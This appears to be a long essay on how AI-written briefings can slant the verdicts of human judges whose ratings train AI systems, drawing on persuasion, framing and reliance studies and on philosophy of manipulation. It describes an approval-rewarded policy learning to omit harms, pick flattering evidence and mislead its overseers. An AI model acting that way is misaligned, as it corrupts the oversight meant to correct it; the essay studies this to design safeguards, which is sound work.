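A briefer that has to report a fixed set of facts can still choose the wording. *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which positive or negative wording changed moral judgements by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. In the paper's own study, which covered judgements of those involved in the 1921 Tulsa race massacre, framing affected only participants who already knew about the massacre, so prior knowledge doesn't necessarily protect a judge from framing.

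The table compares this result with the others that researchers expressed in standard deviations. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person who got the more persuasive version is further towards the side it favoured than a randomly chosen person from the other group. This assumes that answers follow a bell curve. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Comparison | Effect (standard deviations) | Chance |
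|---|---:|---:|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion or an ordinary chatbot | 0.034 | 51% |
| Favourable or balanced conversation about social media | 0.168 | 55% |
| Positive or negative wording in moral judgements | 0.22 | 56% |
| Open persuasion about basic income or an unrelated chat | 0.36 | 60% |
| AI's moral answers with or without reasons | 0.80 | 71% |

These experiments asked different questions of different people, and the last row comes from the smallest sample, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide. But wording seems to move people less than open argument does. That is mildly reassuring, because the slant Giannouris and colleagues measured in summaries was mostly in wording and order.

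The framing average may also be too high. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* lists some meta-analyses that don't correct for publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. The review also reports that the framing effect disappeared when a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem stated both halves of the certain outcome, that 200 people would live and 400 would die. In the clinic's case, the equivalent would be to say that forty of the delayed patients stayed and ten left.

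### Whether truth has an advantage

Slant would be less worrying if people found true claims more convincing than false ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether they do, using questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. People chose between two answers to each question and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, instructed to argue for one answer, right or wrong.

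Across four experiments, AI advisers that disagreed with someone persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. The gap depended on people's initial confidence. It was about one percentage point when they were 50% confident and about 17 points when they were 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident and correct were hard to talk out of their answer.

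The advantage of true answers also depended on discussion with the adviser. In one experiment where people never learned the correct answers, AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. When people saw only a hint naming an answer, true hints succeeded 25% of the time and false ones 32%. Talking to the adviser may have let people notice contradictions and weak arguments.

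Human advisers seemed to benefit more from being right than AI advisers did. In the final experiment, humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, a gap of 32 points. AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap of 15 points. Jones and colleagues didn't find a statistically significant difference between the two gaps, so the difference could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that people are bad at defending claims they don't believe. Human advisers succeeded only 26% of the time when they argued for a false answer they had rejected.

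Some of the AI's advantage when arguing for true answers may have come from models abandoning false ones. In the first three experiments, GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false answer mid-conversation but almost never abandoned a true one. GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth experiment, didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations. Without the conversations in which a model conceded, the overall advantage for true answers fell just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence remained.

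The clinic's judges would probably get little protection from any of this. They would have no firm belief about how many patients will leave next year, and they would read about it instead of discussing it. The AI advisers in the experiment also relied on false statements to defend false answers, making them in 94% of those conversations. A briefer can argue for approving the clinic's schedule using only true statements about shorter waits, so the judge would have no falsehood to catch.

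### From survey participants to paid judges

A briefing should be less influential than the persuasive conversations in these experiments for several reasons, most obviously because a judge would usually read a text rather than have a conversation. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some people a 200-word persuasive message to read. Conversations moved opinion 41% more than the message for one model and 52% more for another, so the message moved opinion by about 7 points out of 100.

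Even that figure overstates the danger from slant, because it compares a persuasive message with no argument at all. A fair briefing would also change a judge's mind, and often should. The danger depends on the difference between a slanted briefing and a fair one, so the social media experiment is a better guide. Suppose judges are evenly split on the clinic's schedule after a fair briefing, and each approves it if their opinion passes some threshold. If a slanted briefing moved their opinions by the same 0.168 standard deviations, approval would rise from 50% to about 57%.

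Developers can also give judges written guidelines and practice cases, which survey participants don't get. If judges compare two actions whose briefings have the same slant, much of that slant may cancel out. But any difference in slant would remain, and a policy could win because its briefing was more flattering.

Other features of the job would make judges easier to influence than the public. Many people already have an opinion about taxes or immigration, but a judge sees each case for the first time. Jones and colleagues found that people were easier to persuade when they were less confident. Self-reported expertise in the subject didn't help people resist, but enjoying careful thought did, and a judge hurrying through hundreds of cases has little time to think carefully.

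Judges also give their verdicts straight after reading, when the AI's influence is strongest. That influence fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the 2026 political experiments again after five to ten months, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. But the developer still has the original verdict after the judge's opinion has moved back.

Experience won't necessarily make judges warier, because they rarely learn how a case turned out. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people discussed four questions with an AI adviser, then a fifth that they had already answered confidently and correctly. When they received no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times talked 48% of them out of the right answer, compared with 38% for an adviser that had been right every time, a difference that wasn't significant. When they received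 feedback after each question, the figures were 21% for the adviser that had been wrong and 67% for the one that had been right.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. If five judges vote independently and each has a 57% chance of approving, the majority approves 63% of the time. Voting tends to cancel out the judges' individual quirks, but it amplifies a bias they share.

Selecting replies for persuasiveness increases the effect further. In part of the 2025 political study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion, then sent the reply with the highest prediction from at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Across the two open models tested, selection added 2.3 points to the effect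 and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. More advanced commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their replies varied less.

Training that rewards approval can compound small persuasive effects over repeated rounds. Suppose a phrase raises approval by only two percentage points, and the policy initially uses it in half its briefings. Under the RLHF formula with β at 0.1, one round of training would raise its use to 55%. If developers ran ten rounds, each starting from the previous result, and judges never noticed, the phrase would appear in 88% of briefings. With a seven-point advantage, it would reach 97% after five rounds.

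An ordinary user study would probably miss the two-point effect. Researchers would need nearly 10,000 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 52% approval. Training could exploit the effect undetected, although the reward model would need very many verdicts to learn such a weak pattern reliably.

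## Whether consequences can be described neutrally

To correct a slant, even one worth only two points of approval, developers need some idea of what a fair briefing would look like. The clinic's facts don't settle this on their own, because somebody still has to choose a time horizon, a baseline and a wording. Even if every briefing tilts the judge somehow, some tilts can be worse than others. The philosopher Robert Noggle makes a similar point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

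### What counts as manipulation

Noggle sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups. One group defines it as influence that bypasses a person's reason, as subliminal advertising supposedly would. Taken literally, this leaves out guilt trips and exaggeration, since people do reason about those. If the definition is widened to cover any non-rational influence, it includes dressing up for a job interview. An influential variant by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits framing effects but not nagging, which people easily notice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes fails.

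Other philosophers see manipulation as trickery, which means getting someone into a faulty state of mind. In Noggle's early version, a belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. A judge whose briefing has a paragraph about shorter waits and half a sentence about the ten lost patients may believe nothing false and still think mostly about the waits, which matter less to the choice. Philosophers disagree about whether the state must be faulty in fact or only in the influencer's opinion.

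The remaining group treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as threatening to sulk.

Most of these accounts concern people, who usually have some idea of what they are doing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) instead describes manipulation by AI along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Its behaviour is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them.

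Suppose that training has given the clinic's policy a habit of writing "some patients had delays on the day", and that nothing in the system plans to mislead anyone. The accounts then disagree:

| Account or dimension | Does it apply to the habitual briefing? |
|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Not literally, since the judge reasons from an incomplete list of facts |
| Hidden influence | The omission is hidden, but Susser and colleagues also require intention |
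| Trickery, in the influencer's opinion | No, because the policy has no opinion about what the judge should believe |
| Trickery, in fact | Yes, if the judge concludes that nobody left |
| Pressure | No |
| Incentive | Yes, because the wording raises approval |
| Intent | Doubtful, because the pattern is systematic but not planned |
| Covertness | Yes |
| Harm | Yes for the patients, if approval keeps the double-booking going; the judge may lose nothing |

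Intent is the hardest criterion to apply. Carroll and colleagues want it to separate accidents from deliberate, systematic patterns, but a trained habit is systematic without being deliberate. One test they discuss is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Højmark and colleagues came close to this test in experiments that changed a model's beliefs about its grader. A briefer that acted purely from habit would pass such experiments, because its behaviour would not change.

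Whether the briefing is harmful depends on what it is compared with. Carroll and colleagues point out that if we compare against a person's starting state, any significant change looks harmful, including learning something from the news. A judge who has read nothing about the clinic is a similarly poor baseline.

Some philosophers would call the habitual briefing only "manipulation-like", but others, including Michael Klenk, would call it manipulation because it is produced without regard for whether it gives the judge good reasons. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests instead attributing intent to a system through its designers or its foreseeable effects, much as the law treats negligence. That seems right for assigning responsibility, since a developer who rewards approval can foresee flattering briefings. But attributing intent this way doesn't establish what the briefing should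 have contained.

### What a fully informed judge would think

A natural standard is that a fair briefing leads the judge to the verdict they would give if they knew everything relevant. Philosophers use a similar idea to explain what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) starts from the simplest version, that something is good for you if you want it. This fails if you want a drug without knowing its long-term effects. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Richard Brandt therefore counted only desires that would survive all the relevant, available information, presented in "an ideally vivid way".

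But someone who had learned all this might want things that don't suit the person who needs the advice. In Shemmer's example, a labourer who had learned to enjoy proving theorems might want to work on a hard one, which tells us little about what would be good for him as he is now. Peter Railton's solution was to ask what the fully informed person would want their actual self to want.

These are theories of well-being, whereas the clinic's judges have to evaluate what happened to other people. But a standard for briefings built on the same idea faces the same difficulty:

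1. A briefing is neutral if it leads a judge to the verdict they would give when fully informed.
2. This standard picks out one verdict only if full information would always lead that judge to the same one.
3. People take in facts through some medium, such as words, pictures or experience, and in some order.
4. The same facts can lead the same person to different verdicts if the medium or order changes.
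5. Some relevant facts concern what an experience is like, and one person may be unable to take in all of them.
6. Full information may therefore not determine a verdict, and there may be no single neutral briefing.

Velleman (1988) raises the objection about the medium in *Brandt's Definition of Good*. A table of waiting times, a photograph of the waiting room and a recording of one patient's account could convey the same delays but would probably move a judge by different amounts. Anyone who calls one of them "ideally vivid" has already decided how much the delays should move the judge.

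Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, focuses on experience. Suppose a judge learned what various lives are like by living them in turn. Each life would affect how the judge experienced the next, so the order would matter. Someone who had just spent a year with a car might find the bus much harder to bear. If the judge forgot each life before starting another, they would have several separate opinions and no obvious way to combine them.

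Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, no one kind of person can fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of indifference to others. An adviser who could appreciate both might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

The main reply is to require less information. Norlin notes that Rosati's objections apply to theories that require knowing everything about one's options, but not to those that require only what a person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also does not require full information. He defends preferences based on accurate information and careful judgement, and allows the amount of information required to vary with the choice. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, drops the information requirement altogether, but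 that wouldn't help here, because a misled judge's approval would count as much as an informed judge's.

Other replies accept some imprecision. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate over Sobel's paper, describes Stephen Campbell's view that rough comparisons between lives are good enough, as they are between flavours of ice cream. It also describes Anton Tupa's view that someone can assess a life from facts about it without living it. One commenter adds that if some informed versions of a person would choose one life and others would choose a different one, the two lives may be incomparable.

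A lower standard makes sense for briefings, but someone still has to decide how much information is enough. Fumagalli quotes two critics who call the idea of complete information "inescapably normative", meaning that it can't be defined without value judgements. Choosing a one-year horizon for the clinic, for example, partly reflects a judgement that losing a doctor after ten months matters. Still, a judge who knows that ten patients left is better informed than one who thinks nobody did, whatever the order or medium in which the facts are presented. The philosophical objections suggest that several briefings could be fair, but not that the clinic's most flattering briefing is one of them.

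David Enoch raised a different problem, also described in *Against utilitarianism*. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and there would be no reason to check the battery.

Judges' verdicts may be evidence about whether the clinic acted acceptably, as an ordinary watch's reading is evidence about the time. If the judges instead have the authority to settle the matter, as in one of Coyne's three roles, it is less obvious why a better-informed verdict should override the one they gave. An example in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) suggests an answer. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible, so the marriage she would get isn't the one she wants. Similarly, a panel that approved "some delays"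 hasn't approved of ten people losing their doctor.

### When there is no settled verdict to distort

The argument so far assumes that an informed judge would hold a stable view. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't reflect one. Some come from people who have no opinion but answer anyway. Others reflect constructed preferences, which people form only when asked.

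Ghafouri and colleagues used an existing dataset in which people had rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and compared the same person's ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings. In 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, the ratings differed by less than 15 points, but in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The comparisons involved only three pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how common such large differences are.

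People may also fail to notice when somebody changes their verdict, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each chose the better chatbot answer in 20 pairs. After four of these choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. People didn't report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

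This doesn't show that people had no preference to begin with. The swap came after the choice, when they could no longer see both answers, so poor memory or trust in the website might explain much of the result. The justification matched the answer they had chosen in 34.5% of cases and the swapped one in 21%. In earlier experiments about moral and political attitudes, people noticed more of the swaps, between a third and a half. Opinions about unfamiliar text may be especially easy to replace, which is a concern for judges who see each case for the first time.

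A slanted briefing can distort a judge's factual beliefs even if the judge had no view on double-booking before reading it, and so no view for it to distort. Ten patients left, so a judge who thinks that none did is wrong, however unsettled their values are.

Slant also changes what the verdict depends on. Suppose that many fair-minded people each wrote a briefing about the clinic, and that approval ranged from 45% to 60% depending on the version, averaging 52%. None of these figures need be the true one. But if training always favoured the version that got 60%, approval would be eight points above average for a reason unrelated to the patients. A version chosen at random might be just as one-sided, but the choice wouldn't consistently favour the policy. A briefing can therefore influence judges and still be neutral in a useful sense, if nothing that gains from the verdict chose the direction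 of that influence.

### Standards that developers could use

Developers could count a verdict as fairly informed if it stays the same when they present the same facts differently. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such stability as one sign of a genuine preference. This test would expose a judge who approves when told that forty of fifty patients stay but objects when told that ten leave. It wouldn't reveal a fact that both versions omit, and a judge who approves of everything would always pass. A judge with no settled view could fail even after an excellent briefing.

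Another possible standard is whether the judge would endorse the influence if they knew about it. Carroll and colleagues argue that people are persuaded rather than manipulated when they are aware of an influence and meaningfully assent to it. Most judges would probably object if they learned that a briefing left out departures because briefings that omit them win approval. But developers may not know what training has selected, and people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Given Wu's results, judges might also defend any verdict they believe they gave.

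It would be better to ask judges, before they see any briefing, whether they would want to know about patients who leave. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that a social media company could ask people how much time they want to spend on its site next month. If the subject is too technical for the judge, Shemmer's condition for good advice could help. It requires that someone the recipient has reason to trust could see the justification for the advice.

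Developers could also require both sides to accept the briefing as fair. The clinic's manager would insist on including the shorter waits, and a patients' advocate would insist on including the ten departures, so this requirement handles omissions better than rewording does. But the result depends on who takes part. Perhaps neither would mention that reminder calls would have worked just as well, and they might settle their disagreements with vague phrases such as "some patients".

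Finally, developers could test whether people who read the briefing can predict what happens. Checking each sentence for accuracy isn't enough, since every sentence in the clinic's most flattering briefing is true. Developers could ask readers how many patients will leave within a year and compare their answers with the eventual number. Someone who had read only about "some delays" might guess two instead of ten. This test would catch omissions, vague wording and misleading true statements without anyone having to decide which verdict is right. It is slow, though, and can't show what would have happened under a schedule the clinic didn't use.

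For factual matters, this last standard seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on judges' memory or insight into their own reasoning. But if the policy wrote the questions, it could leave departures out of them too. The manager and the advocate could write them instead, which would probably be easier than agreeing on a whole briefing, because each could add a question without the other's consent.

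## Giving judges evidence from independent sources

Test questions from the manager and the advocate could reveal that a briefing had left out the departures, but judges would still need a source of information about them. The briefer could find documents that other people wrote and quote the relevant parts instead of writing its own account, leaving the judge to draw a conclusion. For the clinic, the documents might include the appointment records, a complaint from someone who waited two hours, and a study of double-booking at another clinic.

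Requiring the briefer to quote the record should help by preventing it from changing "ten patients" to "some patients". It should also help if judges haven't seen the AI's conclusion, since they then can't simply adopt it.

### Ten versions of one fact-checker

Jain and colleagues ran the best test of this idea. Their fact-checking assistant splits a chatbot's sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and labels the sentence accurate or inaccurate. A program checks that each quotation matches the search results word for word. On 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for real users, the assistant's labels were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

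People did better than the assistant only on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers concentrated on those. They divided people into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two outputs arguing for opposite labels. These are the results for three of the groups:

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the assistant was right | When it was wrong |
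|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and labels | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people working alone, but only 67.3% is consistent with the other two figures in that row. The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row.

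Quotations helped people when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and labels, they relied on it too much, even though the researchers had warned them that it could mislead them. In a further experiment, offering people double pay for accurate work didn't prevent this either.

The assistant checked each sentence up to 50 times, and people saw quotations from an attempt that had reached its most common label, so the quotations were not a neutral sample. When that label was wrong, people still did at least as well as those working alone, even though the quotations came from an attempt that had reached the wrong label. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have contained useful information even when the assistant reasoned badly about them.

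The benefit didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, those working alone got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the assistant's confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Developers would therefore need to keep testing a briefing format as their judges gain experience.

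Practice also makes the study's most impressive result harder to interpret. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the assistant decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people with quotations decided the rest, compared with 89.3% when the people were unassisted. But some of the people with quotations had taken part before, and Jain and colleagues accept that practice may have contributed to their high accuracy.

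### When judges repeat the AI's mistakes

Average accuracy can hide the cases that matter most in training. If *A* is the AI's answer, a judge's overall accuracy is

$$P(A\text{ wrong})\,q_0+P(A\text{ right})\,q_1$$

where *q₀* is the judge's accuracy when the AI is wrong and *q₁* is the judge's accuracy when it is right. Help from an AI can raise *q₁* and lower *q₀* while the total hardly changes. But a judge can only correct the AI when it is wrong, so a fall in *q₀* means that more of its mistakes win approval.

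*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 3,957 questions related to AI safety. The tasks included spotting dangerous plans by AI agents, detecting deception and checking facts. The researchers collected ratings from 416 people and combined three ratings per question by vote.

They tested two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about. The table gives people's accuracy, with the last column calculated from the others.

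| Help | Overall | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Sonnet's possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Without help, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. With Sonnet's help, that share fell to about 7%, so people could have corrected only a little over half as many of its mistakes.

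Offering alternatives didn't seem to make people more critical. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time in a lie detection test and 16% of the time in a test of which chatbot reply a user had preferred. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the hard parts to people, but on questions about culture it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself.

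These comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On the test of dangerous plans, for example, accuracy on detailed unsafe plans was 89.7% without help and 81.2% with Sonnet's help, but all the unassisted ratings for that test came from just 11 people. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model.

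Both kinds of help showed people answers and neither included a web search, so the study doesn't contradict the finding that quotations alone can help. It suggests that the danger of showing conclusions extends well beyond fact-checking.

Such help may add little when the AI is far more accurate than people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested similar methods on tasks where the AI was about 19 percentage points more accurate than people, and each method was only 0.2 points better than the AI alone.

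### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment that separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of sources. They asked 308 people trivia questions that most people get wrong, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Everyone saw an answer from an AI system that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

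| What came with Theta's answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

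A developer who looked only at average accuracy might still add the explanation. On these figures, average accuracy is higher with sources and an explanation than with sources alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, as most current systems would be on questions like these. But with the explanation, people would also accept more of the AI's mistakes.

Contradictions were one useful warning sign in the explanations. Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people were right 30.3% of the time after reading one, compared with 16.7% after reading a consistent wrong explanation. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so differences between the questions might explain part of the gap. Training may also remove this warning sign. When Wen and colleagues trained a model with RLHF, its arguments became more consistent without becoming more accurate.

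An explanation doesn't have to be especially persuasive to increase reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

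None of the explanations made people measurably more accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with no explanation, while the extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. People in the study learned the right answer after every prediction, but the clinic's judges would not.

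### Getting judges to read the evidence

Sources help fully only if people read them, and 189 of the 308 people in the trivia experiment never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Kim and colleagues point out that their sources were all real and relevant, which isn't always true of the links that AI systems provide.

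People read much more when the evidence is on the same page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI system's fact-checks along with two passages they could click to open. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of them opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. People used the passages less when they also had the AI's explanation. The two experiments set different tasks, but a developer who wants judges to read a patient's complaint should probably show them the text instead of linking to it.

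Independent evidence may not correct a judge who has already seen the AI's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 people difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. People saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI. On average, their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. When they found nothing that clearly contradicted the answer, many took that as a sign that it was right.

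After this research, people were right 74% of the time and GPT-4 75%, so they would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer, but these didn't help. When GPT-4 had been wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

No group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't show how much harm the answer did. The questions may just have been too hard. Even so, it would be sensible for the clinic's judges to read the evidence and record a provisional verdict before they see any recommendation.

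### Who chooses the evidence

Withholding the conclusion doesn't stop a briefer from slanting the evidence. Suppose a search returns ten studies of double-booking, and each is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Three studies chosen at random would all be favourable 12.5% of the time. A briefer free to choose any three could show only favourable studies about 95% of the time, while quoting each one accurately.

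Jain and colleagues' assistant had no incentive to do this, because it learned from human demonstrations and wasn't rewarded for the ratings people later gave. A policy rewarded for judges' approval would have that incentive. Their results therefore show that quotations can help when the briefer isn't rewarded for approval, but not that quotations would restrain one that is.

Removing the selection may not work either. One of the ten groups saw the assistant's search results without the selected quotations. This group took longer than any other, but its accuracy was 68.7%, almost the same as for people working alone. The selection seems to have been what helped people, and a briefer could slant it.

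A better solution would be for someone else to choose the search terms and selection rule before the policy acts. For the clinic, the rule might be to quote the five most relevant studies, whether or not they favour double-booking. The judge should also see how many studies the search found and how many supported each side. Requiring one quotation for each side would be simpler, but it would mislead judges if nine out of ten studies had found serious harm.

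The choice of questions can also hide evidence. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work in which an AI system split the task of detecting deception into smaller questions for people to answer. The answers revealed what each conversation was about, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A briefer for the clinic could provide excellent evidence about waiting times but never search for evidence about departures.

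### Sources that only look independent

Documents with different authors can still depend on the same claim. Suppose the clinic's scheduling system drafts the monthly report, the clinic copies the report onto its website, and a local newspaper quotes the website. A judge might see three sources, but the information in all three came from the system.

A judge who doesn't know that some reports were copied can become much too confident. Suppose the judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the schedule caused little harm, and each report of little harm is twice as likely if that is true as if it is false. Three independent reports would raise the probability to 89%. If two of them just copied the first, it should rise only to 67%.

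AI-written text makes this harder to spot, because a model can produce many versions of one claim that don't look like copies. Even a document that no AI system wrote may rely on data from the policy. The booking log might record that the system "notified" a patient when it only sent a message to an old phone number. A useful test of independence is therefore whether the policy could have changed what the document reports.

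Judges need to know where a document came from to apply that test. Warren and colleagues hid the names of their sources, but people still tried to work out how reliable the sources were. A briefing should give each document's author and date and identify any earlier document it relies on. For important facts, someone outside the clinic could phone a few patients and compare their accounts with the log.

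### Effects that haven't happened yet

No document can record how many patients will leave next year, so the closest substitute is often a base rate, meaning how often something happened in similar cases. Suppose that at 40 other clinics that tried double-booking, 16% of the patients who waited over two hours left within a year. That rate suggests that eight of fifty delayed patients would leave. The true number in our example is ten, so the estimate would be a much better guide than "some patients had delays".

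The answer depends on which clinics count as similar. If the briefer used only clinics near a train station, the rate might be 6%, which suggests three departures. Someone who gains nothing from the verdict should therefore choose the comparison group. Showing the rate for more than one group would also help, since a judge who sees both 6% and 16% will at least know that transport makes a difference.

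Records of individual cases can show how the harm happened, which a percentage can't. A judge might read how one patient missed the last bus after a long wait, cancelled the next appointment and never made another. But a few cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. If 20% of delayed patients leave, there is a 33% chance that five randomly chosen records include nobody who left. It would be best to choose the records at random and show them alongside the base rate.

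Developers could also ask human forecasters. In the forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, people who forecast accurately one year tended to do so the next. This suggests that forecasting skill is real and that a track record can reveal it. But most of the questions were about world events over the following months, so success might not carry over to predicting what patients will do.

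Forecasters should receive the same pay whatever the judge decides, and developers can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Ideally, the briefing would include several forecasts, because judges might treat a single number as a fact. People could also rely too much on a forecast because it is a kind of conclusion. But if the forecast is that "between six and twelve patients will probably leave", the judge must still decide whether that is acceptable.

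Finally, the people affected can describe the effects themselves. Only a patient can explain what it was like to lose a doctor they had seen for years. If the clinic hasn't started double-booking yet, patients at a clinic that has could give their accounts. The policy shouldn't choose or summarise these accounts, since it could pick the patients who minded least. Whoever chooses them should include patients who left the clinic.

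A moving account can also have too much influence. One patient's story might influence a judge more than the shorter waits of a thousand others, even if the judge knows about both. Pairing each account with the number of people in a similar position would help, but it wouldn't settle how much weight the story deserves.

These substitutes work best together because judges can use base rates and forecasts to estimate how many people an action will harm, and records and testimony to understand what the harm involves. No published experiment appears to have tested such a combination on judges whose verdicts train an AI system.

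### How people brief other people

Some societies have developed careful ways to inform ordinary people who are asked to judge unfamiliar matters. One is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them written material that supporters of competing views have checked for balance. Participants then discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts from different sides. At the end, they retake the survey.

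An experiment inside a deliberative poll near New Haven, Connecticut, gives some idea of how much this changes people's minds. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) had half the participants start by discussing a local airport's expansion and the other half start by discussing the sharing of tax revenue between towns. They surveyed everyone between the two discussions, so they could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who hadn't yet. Discussion changed opinions considerably on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about before, but only slightly on the airport, which was already a familiar controversy.

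The clinic's judges would be more like the people discussing revenue sharing, so balanced information might affect their verdicts a great deal. But a change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement, and there is no established right answer about how towns should share taxes. People usually know more about the subject after a deliberative poll, which is better evidence that the process informs them than a change of opinion is.

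A deliberative poll usually takes a whole weekend, so developers couldn't hold one for each of the thousands of verdicts they need, but they could hold one for each type of case. A panel of patients, clinic staff and members of the public could decide what every briefing about scheduling must include, such as departures within a year and the longest waits. The briefer would then have to fill in a form that the panel designed.

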